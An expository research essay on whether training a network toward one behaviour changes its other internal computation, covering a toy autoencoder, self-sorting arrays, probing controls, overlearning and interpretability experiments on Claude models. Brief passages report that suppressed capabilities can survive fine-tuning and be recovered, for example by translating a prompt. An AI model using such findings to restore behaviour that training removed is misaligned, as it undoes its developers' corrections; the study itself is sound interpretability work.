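# Does training a system toward one behaviour change its other internal activity? Evidence and tests

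## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a program whose inner workings come from training rather than from a programmer. Developers choose the examples and a way of scoring the answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network until the scores are good. Developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Such a network usually computes more than its task requires. Researchers do not yet know what happens to this extra computation when someone trains the network toward one particular behaviour. It might continue unchanged, fade, or be so closely linked to the behaviour that nobody can change one without changing the other.

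Take a network with one output per attribute. The output is large when the attribute is present in the input and near zero when it is absent. A and B are two of the attributes. An engineer now trains the network further, either to report A more accurately or to stop reporting B. Afterwards B could be in any of these conditions:

- unchanged;
- silent in the output but intact inside, so that a small repair brings the report back;
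- weaker inside as well;
- stronger, because whatever strengthened A strengthened B too;
- damaged, and A with it, because both depended on the same parts.

A silent B and a weakened B look the same from the outputs alone, so telling them apart requires examining the system's internal activity. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built almost exactly this case in a network small enough to trace completely, and it is a good example for explaining the terms.

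### Inside a small network

The input to their network is a list of 16 numbers, one per attribute. A number is zero when its attribute is absent, and each attribute is present one time in ten. The network squeezes the 16 numbers into four and then tries to rebuild the original 16:

$$h = Ex, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b)$$

Here $E$ (the encoder) and $U$ (the decoder) are tables of numbers, $b$ is a list of 16 offsets called biases, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The entries of $E$, $U$ and $b$ are the network's weights, which stay the same for every input. The four numbers in $h$ are activations, which the network recomputes for each input. Each step from one list of numbers to the next is a layer. Language models stack many such layers and alternate them with attention layers, which mix information between positions in the text (Levine 2026, *Math for AI Safety*).

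The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are, in this case the average squared difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$. Each gradient step calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, then changes all the weights at once. Training repeats this thousands of times, changing any weight that contributes to the error regardless of what else depends on it.

Four activations are too few for each of the sixteen attributes to have its own, so each attribute gets a direction instead. When B is present with strength $x_B$, the activations shift by $x_B$ times $e_B$, a fixed list of four numbers that forms B's column in $E$. A feature is an internal pattern of this kind that stands for one property of the input or of the planned output. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than a layer has dimensions by letting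 the directions overlap, which it calls superposition. It also warned that it was very unclear how far this result carries over to real networks. Levine gives an example of five features in a plane, with directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. If two neighbouring features are present together, a reading along one of them gives 1.31 instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference from the neighbour, which the network can tolerate as long as few features are present at once.

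Samanta and colleagues placed A and B in exactly opposite directions. The pair then contributes $e_B(x_B - x_A)$ to the activations, so an input with A alone at 0.3 produces the same contribution as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3. This overlap affects erasure, which means editing an internal state so that a given kind of reader can no longer recover a property from it. When the researchers removed B's direction from 30 such networks, the mean squared error on A rose from 0.0203 to 0.0457. Removing B therefore also damaged A, though through a direct edit rather than training.

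The usual tool for reading a property from a network's activations is a probe, a small, separate predictor trained for that purpose. In Levine's example, the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...", a probe for grammatical number computes a weighted sum of the activations at the last word and predicts "plural" when the sum passes a threshold. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the network runs. The direction steers toward the plural if adding it makes "are" more likely relative to "is". A successful probe does not establish that the network uses the information the probe reads, since that information may only be correlated with what the network uses. To test whether the network uses it, someone has to change the activation and observe the behaviour.

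Both tools require the experimenter to know which property to look for. An experimenter who doesn't know can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of candidate directions, with a penalty that keeps only a few in use at a time. The directions it finds are often easier to interpret than single neurons. Levine leaves open whether they are the features that the network itself uses or just a convenient set of coordinates.

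Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a narrower set of examples. Samanta and colleagues kept their examples and changed the loss, adding a charge for any output on B:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{16}\sum_{i}(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2 + \hat{x}_B^2\right]$$

The training objective still includes the original reward for reporting B correctly, and the best compromise works out to one seventeenth of B's true value. A perfect minimiser's output would therefore be small but still track B. In practice, many of the trained outputs fell almost to zero.

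Whether the network kept information about B after B's output went silent depended on which weights training could change. With the encoder frozen, B's output had an AUROC of 0.505 across 100 networks. AUROC is the probability that a random input containing B gets a higher score than a random input without it, so 0.5 is chance. Restoring B's old bias, a single number, raised the AUROC to 0.815. B had been just under the ReLU's threshold. The recovery was partial, since at a false alarm rate of about 1% the repaired output caught only 35.5% of the inputs containing B. When the encoder could learn at the same rate as the other weights, the length of $e_B$ fell from 0.2000 to 0.0023, restoring the bias did not help, and a linear probe on the activations dropped from 0.867 to 0.511.

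Both results count as suppression, meaning that an activity or its effect on the output is weakened but some of the information remains in the network. Deletion is the stronger claim that no method could recover the information, and one failed probe cannot establish deletion.

None of these runs shows B growing stronger along with A. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports something close to this in language models. Training on documents can tie two behaviours to the same character, but the tie isn't visible until the model is later fine-tuned on one behaviour, which also brings out the other, possibly unwanted one.

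### Unintended relative to which stage?

Calling an activity "unintended" makes little sense without naming a stage of training. The small network, for example, was trained to report B for its first 18,000 steps and penalised for doing so afterwards.

This point matters more for language models. In their first stage, pretraining, they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The loss is an average over tokens, and it is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Pretraining therefore reinforces almost any computation that improves these predictions, including a guess at the writer's age if that helps. No developer had that guess in mind, but it is not a by-product of pretraining, because it lowers the loss. The later stages are narrower. Levine mentions training to follow instructions, training to shape a model's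 personality, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. On a mathematics problem, guessing the writer's age doesn't affect the reward.

Two terms are defined relative to a training stage. The target behaviour is the visible output that the stage rewards. Off-target activity is internal computation that the stage neither rewards nor penalises directly.

The word "directly" matters in that definition because training on other outputs can still change how a network encodes B. Samanta and colleagues took 30 networks that had already gone silent on B, unfroze the encoder, and trained only the other 15 outputs, so B's output had no loss. The length of $e_B$ still fell from 0.2000 to 0.0025. B occurs independently of the other attributes, so its contribution to the shared activations could only disturb their reconstruction, and gradient steps reduced the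 disturbance. In a parallel run, the researchers set B to zero in every input, and whether B's encoding changed depended on the measure. The length of $e_B$ stayed at exactly 0.2000, but a linear probe read B less well than before (0.702 against 0.867), presumably because the other attributes' directions had shifted around it.

### Three views of what to expect

A coupling is a causal link in which changing the target behaviour changes off-target activity, or the reverse. It need not run in both directions. Researchers disagree about how much coupling to expect in a trained network, and what kind.

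Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, suggests in his post *Short thoughts on AI alignment* that a system's intrinsic motivations may have "little to no relationship" with the behaviour its makers impose on it. By an intrinsic motivation he means a regular tendency that the system's rules neither prescribe nor forbid. His simplest example comes from *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024), where numbers moved by the same sorting procedure cluster for a while, although no instruction groups them. He argues that training forces a language model to produce the sentences it does, so people who study those sentences to find its intrinsic motivations may be looking in the wrong place.

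In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, Levin says that nobody yet knows how far such "side quests" are linked to the main task. He says they are linked in biology, because evolution ties what an organism can do to what selection has favoured. His laboratory is investigating the relationship.

"Little to no relationship" also has two possible meanings. It could mean that knowing the task does not help predict the side activity, or that changing the task does not affect the side activity. Levin's account of the sorting programs is hard to reconcile with the second, causal meaning. In the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Mark Solms and Michael Levin discuss explicit and implicit behavioral drives*, he describes the gathering as partly in conflict with the sorting, which eventually separates the groups.

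If the causal reading is correct, training A should not change B beyond the drift that any training would cause. Measuring that drift requires a matched control, which is a training run of the same size with an unrelated target. Steering or erasing B should also not change A. The weaker reading predicts only that A provides no information about B, which is compatible with every condition listed above and so is hard to refute.

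On the entanglement view, changing one function may alter others that depend on overlapping sets of weights. *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights* (Chindemi and Grewe, 2026) argues that ordinary training makes every weight on an active pathway eligible for change without first establishing which function needed correcting. The overlap is probably not accidental. Sharkey and colleagues describe it as a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning that networks generalise because they share computation between cases. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) raises the practical concern that removing a model's knowledge of biology might make it worse at chemistry.

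Entanglement is coupling that arises because two activities share weights or directions, so removing one always alters the other. Shared weights and shared directions need to be measured separately because, as Chindemi and Grewe point out, finding two features along overlapping directions does not by itself show which weights produce them.

On this view, the change in B should grow with the overlap and shrink when the shared parts are protected. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which researchers froze the components that two tasks shared and fine-tuned the remaining weights on the first task. In every combination of model and tasks, performance on the second task was better than after ordinary fine-tuning, by 2.05% to 84.34%. The overlap should also predict the change before training begins. In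 *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), one pretraining curriculum left the internal representations of two tasks nearly parallel and another left them nearly perpendicular. Later training to refuse one task affected the other more when the representations had started out nearly parallel.

On the redirection view, later training mostly reroutes existing computation and leaves it in place. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) describe three things fine-tuning might do to an unwanted capability: transform it minimally, delete it, or amplify the use of some other capability in its place. In their small synthetic models they mostly found a minimal transformation, which they call a wrapper. For example, they took a model that could count how often a certain letter occurs in a string and fine-tuned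 it to count a different letter. If the two counts always differ by the same amount in the fine-tuning examples, the model can get every answer right by running the old counter and adding a constant. A model that does this keeps the old counter, and it gets the new count wrong on any string where the two counts differ by another amount.

If this view holds for B, the network should stop reporting B, a probe should still detect it, and only a few weights should have changed. Removing those weights, or taking a few gradient steps on examples where B is useful, should restore the report much faster than the network could learn it from scratch. Chindemi and Grewe allow for cases like this. They cite work in which translating a prompt into another language recovered part of what fine-tuning had suppressed, and they take this as a sign that the ability had survived but the model had stopped using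 it.

An experimenter could distinguish these views by training A in many networks that differ in how much A and B share, then plotting the change in B inside the network against the amount of sharing. The line should slope if A and B are entangled, and stay flat at the level of the matched control if they are causally independent. Under redirection, the line should also be nearly flat, but B's output may disappear, so the experimenter has to record the output and the internal state separately.

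## A small example: arrays that sort themselves

Levin's sorting programs are a good first case because the whole mechanism fits in a few lines of code. An experimenter can change what counts as a sorted list and see whether the side activity changes too. Zhang and colleagues chose them for their transparency. In living tissue, someone can always attribute unexpected behaviour to an undiscovered mechanism, but a sorting program has no hidden mechanism.

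### Three rules and their mixtures

An ordinary sorting program has one controller, which reads the whole list and moves the numbers into order. Zhang and colleagues removed the controller and gave every number its own copy of a rule. They call each number a cell, and each rule the "cell-view" version of a textbook method:

- Bubble sort: a cell swaps with its left neighbour if its own value is smaller, or with its right neighbour if its own value is larger.
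- Insertion sort: a cell swaps with its left neighbour if its own value is smaller, but only when all the cells to its left are already in order.
- Selection sort: each cell has a target position, initially the far left. If the cell's value is smaller than that of the cell now at the target, the two swap, however far apart they are. If not, the target moves one place to the right.

Each rule on its own sorted an array of 100 cells completely. The researchers then mixed the rules by assigning one to each cell at random, regardless of the cell's value, and each cell kept its rule until the end. They call a cell's rule its "algotype", or type. No rule reads the type of any cell, yet every mixture sorted the array.

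Sorting is the explicit goal here, and the side activity is how the cell types are arranged along the line. Partway through the sort, cells of the same type were next to each other more often than they would be by chance.

### Measuring the clusters

Zhang and colleagues measured this with an "aggregation value", which they define in two ways. In their methods section it is the "percentage of cells with directly adjacent neighboring cells that were all the same Algotype". In a figure legend it is "the probability that a cell's neighbor is of the same type as itself". These are different quantities. When two equally common types stand in random order, both neighbours match a cell's own type only about a quarter of the time, while any one neighbour matches about half the time. The reported starting value is 0.5, so the results presumably use the legend's definition, which amounts to the share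 of neighbouring pairs that match:

$$A = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \mathbf{1}[t_i = t_{i+1}]$$

Here $n$ is the number of cells, $t_i$ is the type of the cell at position $i$, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With 50 cells of each type in random order, the expected value is 49/99, just under 0.5.

If every cell has a different value, $A$ must also end near 0.5. Each cell's value determines its final position, so assigning the types at the start also determines their final order. That order is random because the researchers ignored the values when they assigned the types. Any clustering must therefore appear and disappear during sorting.

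The table shows the peak aggregation value for each mixture and how much of the sorting was complete at that point. The control arrays had two type labels but only one rule, so any clustering in them was accidental.

| Mixture | Control peak | Peak with unique values | Peak with duplicate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.65 | 0.72 (at 42%) | 0.69 (at 100%) |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.61 | 0.65 (at 21%) | 0.63 (at 13%) |
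| Selection and insertion | 0.57 | 0.69 (at 19%) | 0.71 (at 100%) |

Chance can explain why the controls peaked well above 0.5. $A$ varies with a standard deviation of about 0.05 from one random order to another, and a run passes through a thousand or more arrangements, so a highest value of around 0.6 is unsurprising. Zhang and colleagues probably averaged the highest value from each run, which would also explain why they put the peak for the mixed arrays at only 60% in their figure legend.

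The mixtures should therefore be compared with their controls, which leaves margins of 0.07 for bubble and selection, 0.04 for bubble and insertion, and 0.12 for selection and insertion. Each control average comes from 100 runs with a standard deviation of 0.04 or 0.05. If the mixed arrays varied about as much, even the smallest margin would be well outside sampling error. The clustering is real but much weaker than a comparison with 0.5 suggests. A mixture of all three rules peaked at 0.62. This result is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues give 0.5 as the starting value for every mixture, whereas three equally common types in random order would start near one third.

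### Loosening the goal

Zhang and colleagues then asked how strong the clustering would become if sorting did not eventually break up the clusters. They gave the 100 cells only ten different values, with ten cells sharing each value. In a sorted array the fives still come between the fours and the sixes, but they can be in any order among themselves, so cells of one type can stay together within each block of equal values.

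In both mixtures that contained selection cells, the clustering lasted to the end. But peak clustering fell slightly in the bubble-selection and bubble-insertion mixtures, and rose by only 0.02 in the selection-insertion mixture.

Zhang and colleagues claim more than this in the paper's text. They report average final values of 0.65 for bubble and selection and 0.70 for selection and insertion, and write that these are higher than the highest values with unique numbers. For bubble and selection that is wrong, since the earlier peak was 0.72. For selection and insertion the difference is 0.01. In a figure legend they claim only that the *final* values are higher with duplicates than without, which the numbers support. Levin still makes the broader claim in *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, where he says that with repeated numbers the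 clustering "actually goes higher". Zhang and colleagues also report no identical-rule control for the duplicate arrays, so it is unclear how much of these peaks is accidental.

The swapping rules explain why the clustering lasted only in mixtures with selection cells. No rule swaps two cells of equal value. Bubble and insertion cells swap only with neighbours, so in a mixture of the two, one five can never get past another. The fives finish in the order they started, with their types still in random order, so $A$ had to return to about 0.5, as it did without duplicate values. But a selection cell can swap with a distant five and send it past several others, which changes the order of the types among the fives.

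The researchers actually loosened the goal in only the two remaining mixtures, and peak clustering fell in one and rose in the other. If sorting had been limiting a stronger tendency to cluster, the peak should have risen clearly in both. The better description is that sorting eventually broke up the clusters but had not limited how high clustering peaked.

Sorting also creates the clusters. Giving all 100 cells the same value would loosen the goal completely. No rule would then trigger a swap, and the types would stay in their random starting order. Changing the goal therefore changes the side activity, so the two are coupled in at least one direction, and the causal version of "little to no relationship" is false in this system.

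Zhang and colleagues changed the goal in another way, by making one type of cell sort upwards and the other downwards. These arrays never became fully sorted, and their aggregation values settled above 0.5. This is weaker evidence that clustering is a side activity, because the rules now send cells with the same value in opposite directions depending on their type, and so directly cause some separation of the types.

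### A hidden goal or a difference in pace?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a mechanism's explicit goals and emergent behaviours "can be tested separately". This is fair if it means that an experimenter can change the values and measure the types, but it does not mean that the goals and behaviours are independent.

They also write that the clustering can "aim for a specific parameter value", such as 0.69, rather than growing as large as possible. I find no support for this in the numbers, since any process that stops will stop at some value. They define a goal as a state that a system can still reach when something stands in its way, so showing that clustering has a goal would mean disturbing it and watching it recover. They ran a test of this sort on a different behaviour, freezing up to three cells and measuring how much order the array gained after each temporary loss of order. For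 cell-view bubble sort, the average rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. They report no comparable test for clustering.

The paper also considers a simpler explanation, that the types move at different speeds. A selection cell with a low value can jump to the left end in one swap, while a bubble cell moves one place at a time. Selection cells would therefore collect at the left first, and the bubble cells would break up the group as they caught up. Selection sort did need far fewer swaps, averaging 1,095.5 against 2,448.8 for bubble sort and 2,482.8 for insertion sort.

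A difference in pace could also explain why the mixture of bubble and insertion clustered a little, even though the two methods needed almost the same number of swaps. Unlike a bubble cell, an insertion cell has to wait until everything to its left is in order. This affects when swaps happen, but not how many are needed. Each swap of out-of-order neighbours corrects exactly one out-of-order pair. An array of 100 cells has 4,950 pairs, and about half of them, 2,475, start in the wrong order. Any method that only swaps out-of-order neighbours will therefore need about 2,475 swaps, and the mixture averaged 2,476.

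The same arithmetic shows that clustering cannot change the number of swaps in a mixture of bubble and insertion cells, because that number depends only on the starting values. Whether it can in mixtures with selection cells remains an open question, since Zhang and colleagues did not test how changing the clustering affects sorting.

The pace explanation could be tested directly by giving every cell the same rule and letting half of them act less often. If those arrays clustered as much as the mixtures did, differences in pace would be enough to explain the clustering. In the conversation about active inference, Levin suggests another possible explanation, that cells may end up beside their own type because such neighbours are more predictable. The neuroscientist Karl Friston replies that describing a system in terms of goals can be useful for talking about it, but "does not engineer anything".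 He suggests adding noise to the numbers, so that the array never settles, and checking whether the clustering continues. That would be a better test of a lasting tendency than the duplicate values were.

There is little published criticism of the sorting work. The podcaster Brett Hall (2026), in *Ep 259*, questions whether the algorithms' behaviour is surprising at all. A forum user who found the episode persuasive, vladiim, argues in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?* that once every number acts on its own, the researchers are studying a population of simple agents rather than the original algorithm. vladiim adds that John Conway's Game of Life showed in 1970 that simple local rules can produce complex patterns. It is true that the textbook versions could not have shown this clustering, because one controller running one method has no types to cluster.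 But Zhang and colleagues are open about having changed the algorithms in this way, and the objection mostly concerns how novel the result is. It does not explain why the selection and insertion mixture exceeded its control by three times as much as the bubble and insertion mixture did.

Newer measurements from Levin's group are hard to find. Levin promises "a couple more papers" on this kind of thing in *intrinsic motivation in evolved engineered and hybrid systems*, but the foundations section of the Levin Lab's *Peer-Reviewed Papers* has no later title about sorting arrays. His recent theoretical work is about where unprogrammed behaviour comes from. In *Ingressing Minds*, Levin (2026) proposes that non-physical patterns, on the same spectrum as mathematical truths, shape both organisms and machines. The origin of unprogrammed behaviour is a separate question from how strongly a side activity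 depends on a system's goal.

The arrays also provide no evidence about the effects of training, because nothing in them learns and they have no shared weights for training to change. Sorting breaks up the clusters in one run, but the rules stay the same, so a freshly shuffled array will cluster again.

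## Showing that a network computes more than its task requires

Anyone who watches a sorting array can see which types are next to each other. A trained network's activations are long lists of unlabelled numbers, so an experimenter must first establish that the off-target activity exists at all. The statement "the network computes B" can mean three things, each harder to prove than the one before:

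- A probe can read B from the activations.
- B is easier to read from the trained network than from the same network before training.
- Some later computation in the network uses B.

How much an experimenter has to prove depends on the direction of coupling being tested. If nothing in the network uses B, training the target behaviour can still change B, as it did in the small network of Samanta and colleagues, but changing B cannot change the target behaviour.

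### What a probe's accuracy is worth

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its high accuracy may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network computed. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring the probe's contribution by training a second, identical probe on random labels, which they call a control task. They subtracted its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real labels and called the difference selectivity.

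The random labels need some regularity, or no probe could learn them. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary one random label and used it wherever that word appeared. A probe can get these labels right in new sentences only by recognising the word and remembering its label.

Suppose a probe for grammatical number labels 94% of nouns correctly in new sentences. The experimenter then tosses a coin for each noun, so that "keys" counts as heads in every sentence and "table" as tails, and trains the same kind of probe on the coin labels. If it gets 85% right, the selectivity is only 9 points, and memorising nouns could explain most of the original score. A simpler probe that gets 92% on grammatical number and 57% on the coin labels is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity is 35 points, so it provides much better evidence about the network.

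Hewitt and Liang found a contrast of this kind in ELMo, an early language model, using 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Accuracy on the real tags alone would barely distinguish the two probes. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised the second probe's selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points.

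Ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed the order of ELMo's two layers. Probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first. Comparing probe accuracy before and after fine-tuning could therefore be misleading, since accuracy might change only because words became easier or harder to memorise.

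A control task rules out only the shortcut it imitates, and it can also penalise a good probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74.48% of randomly assigned tags right, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The random tag depends only on the word, and the activations usually contain the word's identity, so success on the control task partly reflects information already in the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead scoring a probe by how compactly the labels can be transmitted given the activations. This score reflects how hard the labels are to learn as well as the probe's errors, and it does not require tuning the probe.

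Later work has designed controls around a specific shortcut that probes might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers used probes to predict which internal states from a written chain of reasoning would recover the answer when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. The researchers gave control probes the same shortcut by shuffling the labels among states at the same position. The real probes still beat their controls by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

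Even a highly selective probe does not show that training had anything to do with B. A network with random weights scrambles its input but may preserve the information in it, and Hewitt and Liang note that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a lossless encoding. Experimenters can test for this by running the same probe on the same network before training. Hewitt and Liang present control tasks as a complement to such baselines, so a careful experimenter would use both.

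### Attributes that the training labels left out

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) gave an early demonstration that networks carry information their tasks don't require. They trained networks on seven datasets, then trained a second, small network to predict an attribute the first had not been trained to predict, using the activations of the first network's last hidden layer. In all seven cases, the second network did better than always guessing the most common answer.

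They also tried to remove the attribute, a process they call censoring. In the adversarial version, a rival network is trained alongside the main network to predict the attribute, and the main network's loss falls when the rival predicts poorly. The table shows accuracies in per cent.

| Target task | Other attribute | Best constant guess | Read from the network | Read after censoring | Target accuracy, before and after censoring |
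|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality index from health records | Age range | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 84.3, 80.2 |
| Gender from a face (UTKFace) | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 90.4, 90.2 |
| Gender from a face (FaceScrub) | Identity | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 98.8, 97.9 |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Scene type | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 91.4, 90.8 |
| Author's age from a tweet | Author | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | 76.2, 58.0 |
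| Score given in a review | Author | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | 57.8, 56.8 |
| Identity from a photo of a head | Whether two heads come from one photo | 68.5 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 77.3, 52.0 |

In FaceScrub, a person's identity determines the gender label, so the two are correlated, although Song and Shmatikov describe the attributes as statistically unrelated to the targets. This correlation is far too weak to explain the result. Knowing a face's gender can at most double the accuracy of always guessing the same person, from 1.4% to 2.8%, while predictions from the network's activations were 33.7% accurate.

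It is less clear that training on the target put the information there. When Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, race could still be predicted with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy in test images of four races, almost the same as before. These networks had no racial differences to learn from. They may have learned to detect general facial features that also distinguish races, or they may have passed along differences in the pixels, as an untrained network could. The comparison with a constant guess cannot separate these explanations.

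Song and Shmatikov came closer to showing this in another experiment, where they reused the early layers of the trained networks to learn the other attribute from a small set of examples. They compared these networks with ones trained from scratch on the same examples. The reused networks scored 7.0 to 15.1 points higher on FaceScrub and 7.3 to 13.0 points higher on the tweets, so training for gender or age had produced something useful for recognising individuals. Song and Shmatikov write that the reused networks "always" did better, but on the health records they did worse in three of the five comparisons. The networks for scenes and for photos of heads started with layers already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so their advantage may have come from that earlier training.

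Panwar, Tater and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Overlearning through Disentangled Representations by Suppressing Unknown Tasks*, removed the correlation problem by generating images in which every combination of shape, size, colour, location and background was equally common. They trained an image network only to name the shape, and it reached 99.98% accuracy. Probes on its last layer then identified location with 99.98% accuracy, size with 97.29%, background with 92.05% and colour with 51.25%. The researchers call the colour result "very low", but chance is about 14% because there were seven colours. These results are solid evidence that the attributes can be read from the last layer, but weaker evidence that training made them readable. The researchers report neither a control task nor an untrained network, and a network with random weights might well preserve something as simple as location.

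Song and Shmatikov suggest that overlearning may be intrinsic to some tasks, so that no set of features could reveal a face's gender without also revealing race or identity. The accuracy lost to censoring bears on this entanglement view. The tweet results fit it best, since censoring lowered accuracy on age by 18 points but recovery of authors by only 4. The scene results fit it badly. A second censoring method, which directly penalises the information in the activations, cut recovery of scene types from 31.0% to 2.3%, close to the accuracy of a constant guess, and lowered accuracy on the target by only 1.6 points. In several cases, though, a stronger readout recovered some of the censored information.

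Censoring the early layers of the FaceScrub network had larger effects. At the highest strength, censoring any one of the three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in the image, reduced accuracy on gender by 20 to 45 points. In two of the three cases, accuracy fell to about 53.5%, which is what the network would score by always giving the more common gender. At half that strength, censoring the first layer reduced accuracy by only 1.7 points, and reusing the resulting network for identity gave no advantage over training from scratch at four of its five layers. The large drops at the highest strength may therefore be due to a failure to balance two training objectives, so they do not prove that gender and identity cannot be separated.

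### Concepts carried through an unrelated sentence

The attributes in these image and text classifiers were all properties of the input. A language model can also represent content unrelated to the sentence it is writing. Lindsey (2025) tested this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey instructed a model to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and, in a comparison prompt, not to think about the word.

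Lindsey obtained a direction for each word by recording the activations when the model was about to discuss that word and subtracting the average for many other words. Lindsey then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the activations at each token of the written sentence. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. Directions for unrelated words provided the baseline. This method does not train a classifier on the test sentences, so the memorisation that concerned Hewitt and Liang is not a problem.

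When Lindsey told the models to think about the word, the activations in every model matched it above baseline. The match was weaker when the instruction was not to think about it, but still above baseline in most models. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as the direct instruction. Lindsey also tried pairs of affirmative and negated prompts that only mentioned the word, such as "I often think about" it. The difference within these pairs was much smaller or absent, so the models were not simply reacting to an affirmative or negative phrase around the word.

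In Claude Opus 4.1, the match had fallen to baseline by the last layer, which the model uses to choose its next token. In the older Claude 3 models, the match was still above baseline at that layer, which Lindsey interprets as an impulse to say the word.

These results show that a model can represent content its current output does not need, but not that it does so unprompted, because the instruction asked for this. Lindsey concedes that the representation could be a by-product of preparing to write about aquariums, although the prompt made clear that the model didn't need to write about them.

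### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

A network may not use the information that a probe can read from it. It may have computed that information on the way to something else, or never discarded it. The probes of Song and Shmatikov and of Panwar and colleagues cannot rule this out, and neither can Lindsey's measurements of "aquariums", because these experiments only read the activations. Censoring changes the activations, but it retrains the whole network, so a drop in target accuracy does not show that the original network used the attribute.

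Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, edited the activations of finished models at Anthropic, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began by looking for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

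The fraction measures how much a small change in the activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final layer's activations at position $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and a thousand prompts. They then multiplied the average by the matrix that converts final activations into token scores, which gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. They call this the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-space is the set of activations that can be formed by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

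They compare the J-space to the global workspace, a theory in neuroscience according to which the brain makes a small part of its contents available to many processes at once. Whether the comparison has any bearing on consciousness is a separate question, which the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) take up in a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

Readings from the lens confirmed that models represent content they are told to think about while writing something else. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting, "orange" was the top reading across a range of layers. When it was told to work out 3² − 2, the readings moved from "nine" to "seven" in successive layers, though neither number appeared in the text. Without such instructions, the target concepts almost never appeared in the readings.

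To test whether the model uses a concept's direction, the researchers replaced it with another concept's direction and left the rest of the activations unchanged. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify a spider without naming it. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

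A further experiment tests the residue objection most directly. For 90 two-step prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for the unspoken middle step without using the J-lens, then split the probe's direction into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%. That figure fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space part at its original value, so the remainder acted mainly by changing the J-space later in the network. At least for these answers, the objection therefore largely holds for all but a small part of what the probe read.

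Whether the model uses a piece of information also depends on the task. The researchers gave the model eight passages whose language was obvious but never named, and set four kinds of task about each. The language's name appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all four. In one example, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal activity. The model then identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. The swap had almost no effect on the other two tasks. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text.

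In eleven passages with fixed-width lines, the model broke its own lines in about the right place, which requires some record of the number of characters. No such number appeared in the J-lens during this task, and swapping the numbers there did not move the line break. When the researchers asked the model for the count, numbers appeared in the lens and the same swap changed the answer.

A swap that has no effect does not show that the model leaves the swapped information unused. The model that continued in Spanish was plainly still using the passage's language, and must have been reading it from activations outside the swapped directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives the same caution in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". The evidence for processing outside the J-space therefore concerns where the model reads the information.

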